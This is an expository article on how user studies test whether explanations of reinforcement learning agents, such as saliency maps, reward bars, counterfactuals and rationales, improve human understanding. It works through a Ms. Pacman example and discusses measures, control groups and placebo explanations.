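# User studies of how explanations shape human understanding of reinforcement learning agents

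## How reinforcement learning agents decide, and what explanations of them show

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. Researchers build agents for uses such as games, driving and medical treatment. The finished agent is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell why it made a decision by looking at its weights. Explainable reinforcement learning is the study of methods meant to convey the reason in another form, such as a video, a picture, a chart or a sentence. The field has produced many methods, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviewed more than 250 papers. User studies test whether people understand an agent better after seeing these explanations, and often they do not.

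### One decision in Pacman

Many of the studies use the Atari game Ms. Pacman. The player steers Pacman through a maze, eating pills and avoiding ghosts. A power pill briefly turns the ghosts blue, and Pacman can eat them while they are blue. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents on this game with a reward of 1 for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill, 20 for the first blue ghost (then 40, 80 and 160 for the next three) and −10 for dying.

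Suppose Pacman is at a junction. A corridor to the left has ten normal pills. The path to the right has three empty cells and then a power pill, with a ghost close by. Why does the agent go right?

The state is the situation the agent must act on, here the positions of Pacman, the pills and the ghosts, which the agent receives as screen pixels. The actions are the moves available to it, which are left or right at this junction and at most four anywhere in the maze. The reward is the number the agent receives after each step. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The game also involves chance, because the ghosts do not move predictably. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) used a version in which a ghost chases Pacman with 80% probability and otherwise moves at random.

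The agent compares the two moves by their Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking that action and then following its policy. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, say 0.9, so later rewards count for less. Going left brings one pill per step for ten steps, so its Q-value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² and so on, or 6.5 (leaving out everything after the tenth step). If Pacman goes right, say there is a one-in-four chance that the ghost catches him on the third step. Otherwise he eats the power pill on the fourth step and a blue ghost on the eighth. Weighting these outcomes by their chances and discounting them gives a Q-value of 7.9. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, so it goes right.

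It learned these numbers by playing. In Q-learning, the method behind Septon and colleagues' agents, the program starts with poor estimates and corrects one of them after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s and a are the state and the action just taken, r is the reward that followed, s′ is the new state, γ is the discount factor, and α is a learning rate that sets how far each correction goes. The "max" picks out the best action a′ in the new state. Say the current estimate for going right is 5. The step itself brings no reward, but the best Q-value in the next cell is 8.8, so the target is 0 + 0.9 × 8.8, or about 7.9. With a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate moves from 5 to 5.3. Over many games the value of the blue ghost spreads backwards in this way, cell by cell, until it reaches the junction. Ms. Pacman has far too many possible screens for a table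 of Q-values, so a neural network estimates them from the pixels. (Some agents learn action probabilities directly and have no Q-value for each action. Explanations that depend on Q-values do not carry over to them as they stand.)

A single move is hard to interpret because of the delay between action and reward. At this junction, going left gives an immediate reward of 1 and going right gives none, so anyone who judges by the immediate result will think going right is a mistake. Looking further ahead helps only partly, because different strategies can begin with the same move. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four Ms. Pacman agents. One was rewarded for eating dots, one for eating power pills and ghosts, one for staying alive, and one for losing a life as quickly as possible. The agent rewarded for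 eating power pills and ghosts would go right at the junction. The survival agent might well do the same, since a power pill would protect it, and the agent rewarded for losing a life would go right to meet the ghost.

Knowing the rewards is also not enough to tell what an agent prefers. When Septon and colleagues gave all the reward types full weight, the agent concentrated on normal pills because the maze holds so many of them, even though they are worth the least apiece. The researchers had to watch several full games and inspect the Q-values to find out what each of their agents preferred.

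### Five kinds of explanation

Researchers have tested five main kinds of explanation on people, and each answers a different question about the step to the right.

A policy summary is a small set of clips or states chosen to show how the agent behaves overall. It helps a viewer judge whether the agent typically goes after ghosts. Amir and Amir's algorithm picks the states with the widest gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. At the junction that gap is only 1.4, so the summary would probably leave out this decision in favor of one where a wrong turn is fatal.

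A saliency map is an overlay meant to show what on the screen the agent's decision depended on. It marks the parts of the screen to which the agent's output is most sensitive. One common way to make it is to blur or blank out a patch of the image, run the network again and color the patch according to how much the output changed. For example, the power pill and the nearby ghost might glow while the row of pills on the left stays dark.

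Reward decomposition splits the Q-value into named types of reward, usually drawn as bars. The agent learns a separate Q-function for each type and adds them up to choose its action. The bars answer the question of what the agent expected to gain and to risk with each move:

| Type of reward | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pills | 6.5 | 0 |
| Power pill | 0 | 2.7 |
| Blue ghost | 0 | 7.2 |
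| Dying | 0 | −2.0 |
| Q-value | 6.5 | 7.9 |

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* that the bottom row shows how strongly the agent prefers one action, but not which costs and benefits produced the preference.

A counterfactual explanation tells the user why the agent did not take another action, such as going left. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, define a counterfactual state as one that differs minimally from the real state but in which the agent's policy picks another action. For example, if a second ghost near the power pill raised the chance of capture from a quarter to a third, the Q-value of going right would fall to 6.1 and the agent would go left. Other counterfactual explanations keep the real state and describe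 what the other action would have led to, in this case ten pills and no ghost.

A rationale is a justification in natural language, such as "I went right because the power pill would let me eat the ghost." In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) trained a network to write rationales for an agent that plays the arcade game Frogger, using recordings of people who explained their moves aloud as they played. A rationale therefore describes how a person might have justified the move, and Ehsan and colleagues state that it need not reveal how the agent actually decided.

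Of the five, only the policy summary is a global explanation, which describes the agent's strategy as a whole. The other four are usually local, meaning they explain one decision in one state. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) argue in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* that the two kinds complement each other. A reel of clips shows what the agent does elsewhere in the maze, which a saliency map of the junction can't, but it doesn't show what information the agent used. The two can also be combined, for instance by laying a saliency map over each clip.

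Explanations of single actions and explanations of whole policies both miss some behavior that falls between them. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) pooled three surveys of the field and counted 192 papers on explaining whole policies and 105 on explaining single actions, but 11 on sequences of actions and 3 on the agent's objectives. Their interest is in recurring habits. They imagine a music recommender that works well except that it plays the same song for 10% of requests. Each choice of that song is unremarkable on its own, so a local explanation has nothing unusual to explain, and an explanation of the whole policy would make the habit hard to notice among everything else the system does. A Pacman agent that hunts ghosts slightly too often poses the same problem.

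### Convincing, accurate and useful

Researchers hope to improve the viewer's mental model, the internal picture of how the agent works that a person uses to explain and predict it. The idea is older than the field. In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), Norman reported that people using pocket calculators pressed the clear button several times, even on machines that did not need clearing, and gave reasons such as that a press sometimes does not register. Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete, unstable and usually not technically accurate, but must work well enough for the person's purposes. A viewer who has concluded that "this agent goes for ghosts" has such a model, which leads to the right prediction at the junction but the wrong one once the second ghost appears.

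Norman also distinguished the model in a person's head from the researcher's reconstruction of it. Researchers have only the reconstruction, which they build from what participants say, predict or choose, so their conclusions depend a good deal on which of these they score.

An explanation's plausibility is how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what caused the agent's behavior. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) write that researchers often confuse the two, which they consider dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that is convincing but wrong.

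For example, suppose there is also a ghost some way behind Pacman at the junction, and the rationale given is "I went right to get away from the ghost behind me." A human player might say the same. But the agent prefers right because it expects 7.2 for a blue ghost. If removing the ghost behind Pacman doesn't change the Q-values, the rationale is false, and it misleads the viewer, who expects a cautious agent and then sees it charge at the next ghost.

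Visual explanations can mislead in the same way. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined a popular reading of saliency maps from Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. The map highlighted the area around a gap in the bricks, suggesting that the agent had learned to aim at such tunnels. When they moved the tunnel to the mirror-image position, the highlighting did not follow it.

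An explanation can also be accurate but uninformative, a failure that gets less attention. "The agent went right because right had the higher Q-value" is accurate, but the same kind of statement is true of every move the agent makes. Rachum and colleagues borrow an example from the literature on explanation in which someone asks why their barn burned down and is told that there was oxygen in it. The person wanted to know why this barn burned and the neighbors' did not, and all of the barns contained oxygen. The Q-value answer likewise doesn't single out anything about this junction. Even a faithful saliency map can leave a viewer unsure why the agent moved as it did, because a highlighted ghost may be one the agent is hunting or one it is avoiding.

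A good score in a user study does not show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented program that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and they make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection to how the program reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgment, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the system and not need one. Testing faithfulness requires a separate check on the agent itself, such as moving the tunnel.

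Septon and colleagues argue that reward bars are part of how the agent chooses its actions, whereas a saliency map comes from an analysis after training and may not match what the agent learned. That seems right, but the bars only show what the agent expects, so if it has misjudged the risk from ghosts, even faithful bars will reflect that error.

### Who needs to understand the agent

Developers need explanations to find faults, and Towers and colleagues call debugging a core application of the field. As an example of a serious fault, Rachum and colleagues cite robotaxis that learned to brake unnecessarily hard near cyclists, which raises the risk of a rear-end collision. A developer who sees Pacman go right wants to know whether the reward for ghosts is too high or the agent has underestimated the danger, because each problem needs a different fix. A chart of Q-values by reward type is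 not too much detail for a developer trying to find this out.

An explanation of a single decision at a junction is less useful to someone choosing between agents. Amir and Amir asked people to select a Pacman agent to play on their behalf, a choice that depends on how each agent performs across the situations that decide a game. Olson and colleagues describe a related use, acceptance testing, in which the future user watches a replay of the agent before putting it to work, stopping at key moments to check whether it is responding to the right things.

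People who work with an agent have to predict what it will do, often with little time. Huber and colleagues give the examples of a driver who must foresee when an autonomous car will fail and hand back control, and a clinician who must decide whether a recommended treatment fits what the patient wants. The clinician can stop to study one recommendation, but the driver needs to know beforehand which situations the car handles badly, and an explanation of its last turn may not help much with that.

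## Choosing a measure of what people have understood

Drivers and developers need to know different things about an agent, so no single test of understanding suits both. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) recommends using more than one test, because people who do well on one may do badly on another. It cites an older experiment in which people ran a simulated industrial process well despite having a limited and even incorrect idea of how it worked.

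### Predicting the next action

The most direct test is to show participants a situation and ask what the agent will do. Anderson and colleagues did this in a 2019 study, using a small strategy game they built. The agent controls a tank on a map with four quadrants and must attack an object in one of them. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points for damaging friends. At each of 14 decisions, participants clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack. They then saw what it did, along with an explanation if their group received one. Because each explanation came after the prediction, participants had to apply what they had learned from earlier ones. A test that shows the current explanation first is easier, and may measure only whether people can read it.

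The guessing level is the score a person would get by choosing at random. With four quadrants it is 25%, or 3.5 of the 14 decisions. But participants had been through a tutorial, and anyone who knows that hitting friends loses points can rule the friends out. The first map had two enemies, so ruling out the friends raises the guessing level to 50%. The fifth had only one enemy, and nearly everyone predicted correctly. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), the longer account of the study, lists four decisions that at least 75% of the participants without any explanation got right, so those decisions mostly test knowledge of the game.

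Decisions where the agent does not act as a sensible player would are more informative. On the fourth map, an enemy tank threatened a friendly city, but the agent ignored it and attacked something else. On this decision, 77% of participants were wrong, many because they expected the agent to deal with the tank. A score below the guessing level usually means that people are applying a wrong rule. An average over all 14 decisions hides this, and Anderson and colleagues report that the differences between situations would have canceled out. However, a study made up only of such decisions would give no credit for knowing what the agent usually does.

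Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe further limits of asking people to predict an agent's next action. An agent may take hundreds of actions to reach a goal, and a person who can predict each one may still not know what the goal is. The question is also hard to ask when the agent can choose from very many actions or a continuous range of them. And it can't be used to test explanations that state the next action, because they give away the answer.

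They suggest instead asking people to name the agent's next sub-goal, or a change to the situation that would make it act differently. But there is no agreed definition of a sub-goal, so researchers would have to label the right answers by hand. Asking about changes doesn't work for counterfactual explanations, because they often contain the answer.

### Describing the strategy

In a retrospection task, participants watch an agent and then describe its strategy or pick out what matters most to it. After the 14 decisions, Anderson and colleagues asked participants to "describe the steps in the agent's approach or method". They scored the answers with this rubric:

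| What the answer states | Points |
|---|---|
| The agent follows a consistent rule | +25 |
| It tries to maximize its score | +25 |
| It attacks enemies rather than friends | +25 |
| It prefers large forts to small ones | +12.5 |
| It prefers enemies with more health | +12.5 |
| A subtler point, such as that it turns reckless when it is about to die | +5 or +10 |
| A smaller mistake, such as a misreading of the game's rules | −2 or −5 |
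| A wrong objective, such as keeping its own tank safe | −15 |

The first five rows cover the four basic concepts, with the fourth split in half, and add up to 100%. Two researchers, one of whom had helped design the agent, independently coded the same 20% of the answers. They reached 90.2% agreement on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of codes that both assigned by the number that at least one assigned. One of them then coded the rest. The team also tried other values for the small credits and deductions, which had little effect on how the groups compared.

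High agreement shows that the coders applied the rubric in the same way, but there are two reasons to doubt that the rubric measures understanding of this agent.

A person could earn 75% of the description score without watching the agent. Almost any trained agent follows a consistent rule and tries to maximize its score, and the preference for attacking enemies follows from the rules of the game. In practice, only 46 of the 124 participants mentioned maximizing the score, and 36 of those had seen reward bars. The bars may have taught them the rubric's vocabulary as well as something about the agent. Experience with strategy games seems to have helped too. Among participants who saw no explanation, it correlated at 0.44 with the description score but only at 0.09 with the prediction score.

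The other problem is that the four concepts describe what the designers wanted the agent to do, which it did not always do. At the sixth decision, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health. One participant who saw no explanations predicted this correctly and gave the low health as the reason. If the same person had later described attacking weak targets as the agent's general rule, they would have lost points under the rubric.

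### Picking the objects that matter

Huber and colleagues used a quicker form of retrospection. Participants watched videos of three Pacman agents and, for each one, chose up to three objects they thought were most important to its strategy. The options were Pacman, normal pills, power pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries. Two of the researchers set each object's score before the study began.

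For example, one agent received a reward only for eating power pills. Participants gained a point for ticking power pills and another for ticking Pacman, because the agent relied on Pacman's position. They lost a point for each of the other four objects they ticked. For the other agents, they lost half a point for ticking an object that contributed to the reward but that the agent did not focus on. Anyone who ticked more than three objects scored zero.

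Guessing with all three ticks scores −1 on average here, because each random tick has a two-in-six chance of earning a point and a four-in-six chance of losing one. A participant who knows nothing would do better by ticking nothing, which scores 0. The best possible score is 2, which requires ticking only the two right objects. A participant who feels obliged to use all three ticks can score at most 1.

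Huber and colleagues also asked for written descriptions, which a coder from outside the team sorted into 67 concepts and then 16 groups. Participants gained a point for each correct group, lost a point for each wrong one, and scored nothing for by-products of the strategy. Saliency maps seemed to help slightly with the descriptions but not with the ticks. Huber and colleagues suggest that people without the maps ticked Pacman because he matters to a human player, without realizing that the agent was watching the area around him. Someone who had realized this would also tick Pacman, so the ticks don't show who understood the agent.

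### One participant under both schemes

Suppose a participant watches the power-pill agent, ticks power pills, ghosts and blue ghosts, and writes:

"It follows the same rule every time, which is to do whatever earns the most reward. For this one that means power pills. It doesn't care about ghosts, not even the blue ones, but it'll go for a cherry if one comes past."

Anderson and colleagues wrote their rubric for a different game, but it is easy to adapt. The first two concepts can stay. The third becomes "prefers power pills to everything else", and the two halves of the fourth become "ignores ordinary ghosts" and "ignores blue ghosts". The remark about the cherry is a small mistake.

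| Scheme | Points | Total | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description rubric | 25 + 25 + 25 + 12.5 + 12.5 − 5 | 95% | All basic concepts: 100% |
| Object selection | 1 − 1 − 1 | −1 | Best: 2; three random ticks: −1 |

This person understands the agent very well according to the rubric, but no better than someone choosing at random according to the ticks. The scores differ because "important" can be read in two ways. The participant ticked the ghosts because the agent's indifference to them was striking, while the scoring counts only what the agent pursues or relies on.

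The reverse can also happen. Someone who ticks power pills and Pacman gets the full 2 points. If they then write only that the agent prefers power pills because it wants to hunt ghosts, they earn 25 for the preference and lose 15 for the wrong objective, for a score of 10%. Researchers who used only one of these measures could not detect the disagreement. Hoffman and colleagues recommend that participants who make predictions also rate their confidence and explain their answer, and the same would help when participants tick items.

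### Ranking priorities and identifying the goal

Some measures take the right answer from the agent's training, so nobody has to judge what counts as correct. Towers and colleagues describe an earlier study, *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), in which participants picked the two sources of reward that mattered most to a Pacman agent. Their answers were scored against the weight of each source in the reward function. Someone guessing would pick the right pair one time in three if the list had three sources, and one time in ten if it had five. The weights are not always a good guide to the agent's behavior. Septon and colleagues' agent, for example, preferred normal pills, but a participant who noticed this would lose marks under an answer key based on the size of each reward.

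In goal identification, participants say which of several known reward functions an agent was trained on. Towers and colleagues (2025) asked participants to choose among the goals of their four Pacman agents. The nominal guessing level of 25% is an imperfect baseline because the four answers were not equally hard to recognize or equally tempting.

One of their explanations showed the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. Participants who saw it identified three of the four agents at close to the guessing rate of 25%, but they identified the fourth, whose goal was to lose a life, 50.5% of the time. Only the fourth agent had negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. Another explanation stated the agent's next action. Participants who saw this one identified the survival agent 46.5% of the time, but they gave "survive" as 36% of their answers across all four agents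 (144 of 400). For that goal, 36% is a fairer benchmark than 25%, and participants beat it by only 10.5 percentage points. Researchers who use this measure should publish the full table of right and wrong choices, as Towers and colleagues did.

The number of questions matters too, because people can do well on a short test by guessing. Each participant answered four questions per explanation. Someone with a 25% chance of guessing each answer correctly has a probability of 4 × 0.25³ × 0.75 + 0.25⁴, or about 5%, of getting at least three right, so about five in every 100 guessers would appear to have understood the agents. Five of the 100 participants did that well with saliency maps, compared with 44 who saw videos of the agent in similar situations during training.

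Goal identification suits debugging, because a developer often wants to know whether the agent is pursuing the intended goal. But researchers must train a separate agent for every goal on the list, and they can't test an explanation that names the goal with this measure.

### Choosing between agents

In an agent comparison task, participants choose which of two agents should act for them. Huber and colleagues had participants compare three pairs of Pacman agents and paid them ten cents for each correct choice. The correct choice was the agent with the higher average game score over 10,000 recorded steps. They blacked out the lower half of the videos to hide the score counter, because participants could have used it to choose correctly without understanding the agents.

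A guesser gets half of these choices right, so three comparisons per person reveal little about any individual. The task also doesn't show why someone chose an agent, and one lucky clip may be enough to settle it. It is still close to the decision that a buyer or manager has to make. (Huber and colleagues treat it as a measure of appropriate trust, a separate question from whether people understand the strategy.)

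### Asking people whether they understand

The easiest method is to ask users whether they understand. Hoffman and colleagues define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, and built a short scale to measure it. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) reprints a current version with eight statements, each rated from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statements cover whether users understand how the system works; whether they find the explanations satisfying, detailed enough, complete and useful for their goals; and whether they learn how to use the system, how accurate it is and when to trust it.

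The original evidence for the scale was thin. Thirty-five people at a meeting of researchers in the field judged whether each draft statement was essential, useful or unnecessary. Hoffman and colleagues dropped one about irrelevant details that many found confusing. Eight volunteers then rated good and bad explanations of things like cruise control, giving the good ones 42.75 points on average and the bad ones 30. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance, although the researchers had written the bad versions to be sparse and partly wrong. The test showed that people can tell a poor explanation from a decent one when its faults are plain. It did not show that people who feel more satisfied understand more. (A journal version of the measures followed in *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023).)

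The wording also varies. The question in the 2018 draft was whether people understood the explanation. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) uses a statement about the system instead: "Through the explanation, I know how the machine learner works". Someone can understand an explanation without knowing how the agent works, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Huber and colleagues wrote their own adaptation, asking for instance whether the videos gave people an idea of the agents' strategies.

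### Behavior or impressions

Gyevnar and Towers argue that ratings alone can't show that an explanation works. Ratings record opinions, which may shift with who is answering and how the question is phrased. Yet researchers often declare an explanation successful because people rated it highly, without testing whether it served its purpose. Gyevnar and Towers want studies to measure actionability, which they define as an explanation's ability to affect what people do. For debugging, studies could test, for example, whether people can predict the agent's actions and identify its goals. For teamwork, they could measure the score that a person and an agent reach together, or how often the two get in each other's way. Gyevnar and Towers also suggest recording how long people take to answer, which is easy but gives very noisy data.

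The results that Towers and colleagues published later in 2025 support this. Participants rated their understanding of each explanation from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Goals identified | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Statement of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

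People rated their understanding of the statement of the next action almost as highly as that of the video, but their accuracy with the statement was close to chance. The expected rewards came second in accuracy and last in the ratings. A researcher using only the ratings would have ranked the explanations in the wrong order.

The word "objective" can be confusing here because papers use it differently. Gyevnar and Towers use it for observable human behavior. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a set of automated tests for explanation methods, uses it for measurements that involve no people, such as fidelity to the agent, and classes all human assessment as subjective. It also warns that relying too heavily on human evaluation may reward explanations for being persuasive. That concern applies to behavioral tests too, because a false rationale can change what people do. Actionability is therefore useful only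 if it moves people toward the right answer.

There is still good reason to ask for impressions. Gyevnar and Towers themselves recommend it, because people may not adopt an explanation they dislike, and because someone with a strong false belief about an agent may be worse off than someone who saw no explanation. Only a study that collects both impressions and test results can detect such a belief. In Towers and colleagues' study, participants who saw the training videos were right 60% of the time when very confident and 31% when unconfident, so their confidence was somewhat informative about their accuracy. Participants who saw the statement of the next action were right 21% of the time when very confident and 29% when unconfident. Test scores also cannot measure how mentally demanding and frustrating participants found a task, which Anderson and colleagues asked about using a standard NASA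 questionnaire.

A sensible study therefore chooses a behavioral test that matches what its users will have to do, and asks for ratings alongside it.

| Measure | Guessing level | Main weakness | Purpose it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next action | One in the number of actions; higher for people who know the game | Little information about long-term aims | Working alongside an agent and anticipating it |
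| Free description with a rubric | Not fixed; general statements can earn points | Slow to score; depends on what people think to write | Finding out what people believe, including their mistakes |
| Picking important objects | Depends on the scoring; can be below zero | Right answers for wrong reasons | A quick check of what people think the agent pursues or relies on |
| Ranking priorities | One in three for the top two of three | Reward weights may not match behavior | Checking whether people see the agent's trade-offs |
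| Identifying the goal | One in the number of goals, if all are equally tempting | A separate agent for every goal | Debugging an agent that may have the wrong goal |
| Choosing between agents | One in two | No information about the reasons | Deciding which agent to put to work |
| Scales of satisfaction and understanding | None | Can be high when understanding is poor | Judging whether people would use an explanation and, next to a test, whether they are overconfident |

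## Setting up the comparison: agents, control groups and participants

Researchers usually build agents whose strategy they already know, so that they can score participants' understanding against a correct answer. They must then decide what the control group will see, whom to recruit and how many people to include.

### Agents with a known strategy

Researchers can give agents known strategies by training them on the same task with different rewards. Septon and colleagues did this in Pacman and a driving simulator. In the simulator, the "Good Citizen" agent earned 8 points for keeping to the right-hand lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speeding up. "Fast and Furious" earned 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants had to work out which of these behaviors each agent preferred.

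The difficulty of the comparison depends on how different the agents are. If they behave very differently, participants can answer from a plain video, and an explanation adds little. If they are too similar, hardly anyone succeeds. Septon and colleagues' ghost-hunting Pacman agent had almost the same Q-value for blue ghosts as for normal pills, and no group ranked these two correctly more than 31% of the time. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) asked which of two Pacman agents would survive longer, and had to leave out one pair because both agents survived for nearly the same time.

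Agents also make mistakes. Towers and colleagues trained theirs for 10 million steps and noticed that the agents sometimes made moves that did not serve their goal. A participant who treats such a move as a clue to the goal may reason well and still be marked wrong.

Another way is to hide an object from the agent. Olson and colleagues wanted a fault that people could not see by watching the agent play Space Invaders, in which a ship shoots at descending aliens and shelters behind barriers. Most of their attempts failed. An agent that could not see half of the screen played only in the other half, and one that could not see bullets spent most of the game under the barriers. Hiding the barriers made no difference because the agent learned where they were. An agent that could not see the aliens never learned to play well. Finally, they hid the agent's own ship. This agent scored about as well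 as a normal one, but needed 160 million game steps of training.

In the *GANterfactual-RL* study, Huber and colleagues argue that hiding an object from the agent makes the task too simple, because participants can look for something the explanation never changes without working out any strategy. Olson and colleagues' participants could do this, since the faulty agent's ship stayed still in every counterfactual image. Their task therefore tests whether people can find a blind spot, which is useful to know but doesn't show that they understand how the agent plays.

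In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded the move a strong expert agent would make. Some agents learned to copy the expert with these hints available, while control agents learned with random hints. All the agents scored at least as well as humans, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play.

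The weakness is that the hints sit apart from everything else, so a saliency map only has to light up one strip of the screen. Real faults can be messier. Some of Greydanus and colleagues' half-trained Pacman agents seemed to follow the corridors with missing dots instead of Pacman himself, and a viewer could easily take a highlighted corridor for a sensible thing to look at. (The agents with hints also learned by imitation and not from rewards, so strictly speaking they were not RL agents.)

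### What the control group sees

Suppose a researcher explains the Pacman agent's move at the junction with the sentence "The agent went right because it expects to catch a blue ghost there." People who read a series of such sentences then predict the agent's later moves better than a control group does. What this shows depends on what the control group saw:

| The control group sees | Rival account this rules out | What could still explain the difference |
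|---|---|---|
| Only the rules of the game | People could have answered from knowing the game | The situations shown, or the effect of getting any explanation |
| The same junctions and moves, without the sentences | The situations were informative on their own | The effect of getting any explanation, such as closer attention |
| The same junctions and moves, with "The agent went right because it judged this to be the best move" | Any sentence of that length would have helped | Harm done by the empty sentence |

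An empty explanation like the one in the last row is called a placebo, or placebic explanation. Most studies instead compare an explanation with no explanation, according to *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018).

It is surprisingly hard to design a control group that lacks only the explanation. In *CausalXRL* (2026), a study of causal models as explanations for a strategy game, only the control group could look back at earlier states of the game, so a difference between the groups could come from either the causal models or this access. Septon and colleagues showed people videos of the agent, but switched to still images when they added reward bars, because bars take time to read. The people with bars therefore couldn't see what happened before and after each moment. This disadvantage doesn't explain why the bars helped, but it could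 have hidden part of their benefit.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, ran into a similar problem when they taught people chess tactics. One group read explanations such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", another read "This move is the most advantageous", and a third read nothing. Each explanation briefly blurred the rest of the screen, so the group without explanations could play faster, and the score depended on time as well as moves. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that the interruptions annoyed people and kept both kinds of explanation from clearly outperforming no explanation in the final test or the ratings.

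Placebo explanations matter most when the outcome is trust or satisfaction. An older psychology experiment found that people were more willing to grant a request that came with a reason, even an uninformative one. Eiband and Buschek (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested this with software that recommended healthy food, and empty explanations raised trust as much as real ones. If they had compared the real explanations only with no explanation, they would have attributed the increase in trust to the explanations' content.

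Expectations can improve performance too. *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* (2024), from the Finnish research center FCAI, describes an experiment showing this effect and concludes that studies without placebo controls may have favored AI systems. Researchers should therefore tell both groups the same things about the agent and how helpful the explanations are likely to be.

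But a placebo explanation can have effects of its own. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), Shymanski, Brue and Sen taught people to choose the best age to claim a US Social Security pension. People given real explanations made significantly fewer test errors than those given empty ones (p = 0.0025), but not significantly fewer than those given no explanation (p = 0.07). The group with empty explanations made the most errors, though its difference from the no-explanation group could be due to chance. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019), Nourani, Kabir and colleagues found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. A study that compares an explanation only with a placebo may therefore measure the placebo's harm along with the explanation's benefit, so it is safer to include a no-explanation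 group as well.

An uninformative sentence is easy to write as a control, but a saliency map or bar chart has no obvious uninformative version. Researchers can instead borrow a real explanation from another case. Ehsan and colleagues used a randomly chosen human rationale as a lower benchmark and, as an upper one, the rationale that three researchers had unanimously picked as the best for that move. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) paired energy forecasts with explanations written for other forecasts. Their judges were language models, so only the method carries over to studies with people. A borrowed explanation has the right length and vocabulary, but it can be false rather than just uninformative. For example, reward bars from another junction might wrongly show a large gain for going left.

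### Separating the explanation from the choice of states

Researchers studying explanations of single decisions must choose which decisions to show, and that choice is itself an explanation. When a Pac-Man agent at a junction passes up ten pills to chase a ghost, viewers learn something about its priorities without any added explanation. They learn very little from seeing it in an empty corridor, even with a saliency map overlaid.

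For this reason Huber and colleagues, in their study of saliency maps, did not try to test the maps alone. They used a two-by-two design, which varies two things independently and gives each combination to a different group. Half of the participants saw clips chosen by a version of Amir and Amir's algorithm, which looks for moments when the choice of action matters, and half saw clips picked at random from the agent's play. Within each half, some saw the clips with saliency maps and some without. These are the mean scores for picking the objects that mattered to the agents, added up over three agents:

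| | Random clips | Chosen clips |
|---|---|---|
| No saliency map | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| Saliency map | 0.73 | 2.55 |

The rows show the effect of the clips, and the columns show the effect of the maps. If the researchers had compared only random clips without maps (1.50) and chosen clips with maps (2.55), they might have credited the maps with the gain of 1.05, even though nearly all of it came from the clips.

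Random selection can produce an unusually good or bad set by chance, so Huber and colleagues made ten random sets and divided them among the participants. If the goal is only to find out which explanation works better, showing every group the same states is enough. Olson and colleagues did this, choosing the states by a fixed rule based on how evenly the agent's probabilities were spread over its possible actions. Picking them by hand would have let the researchers favor states where their own method looked good.

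### One explanation per person or several

In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one condition, so seeing one explanation can't affect how they respond to another. However, the groups may differ by chance. In the *GANterfactual-RL* study, the control group was 40% women and had the least favorable attitude to AI, while the group shown the new counterfactuals was 26% women and had the most favorable attitude.

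In a within-subjects design, each participant sees every condition, so differences between people matter less. But participants can't forget what they have already learned about an agent. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students plain videos of two agents playing Breakout, then the same videos with saliency maps. More students picked the sounder agent after seeing the maps, but by then they had also watched the videos twice. A group that watched the plain videos twice would have shown how much of the change came from repetition.

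Towers and colleagues showed each of 100 participants all four of their explanations in random order, which spreads the effects of practice and fatigue evenly across the explanations. Randomizing does not remove carryover, since someone who has just watched the training videos may interpret a saliency map differently.

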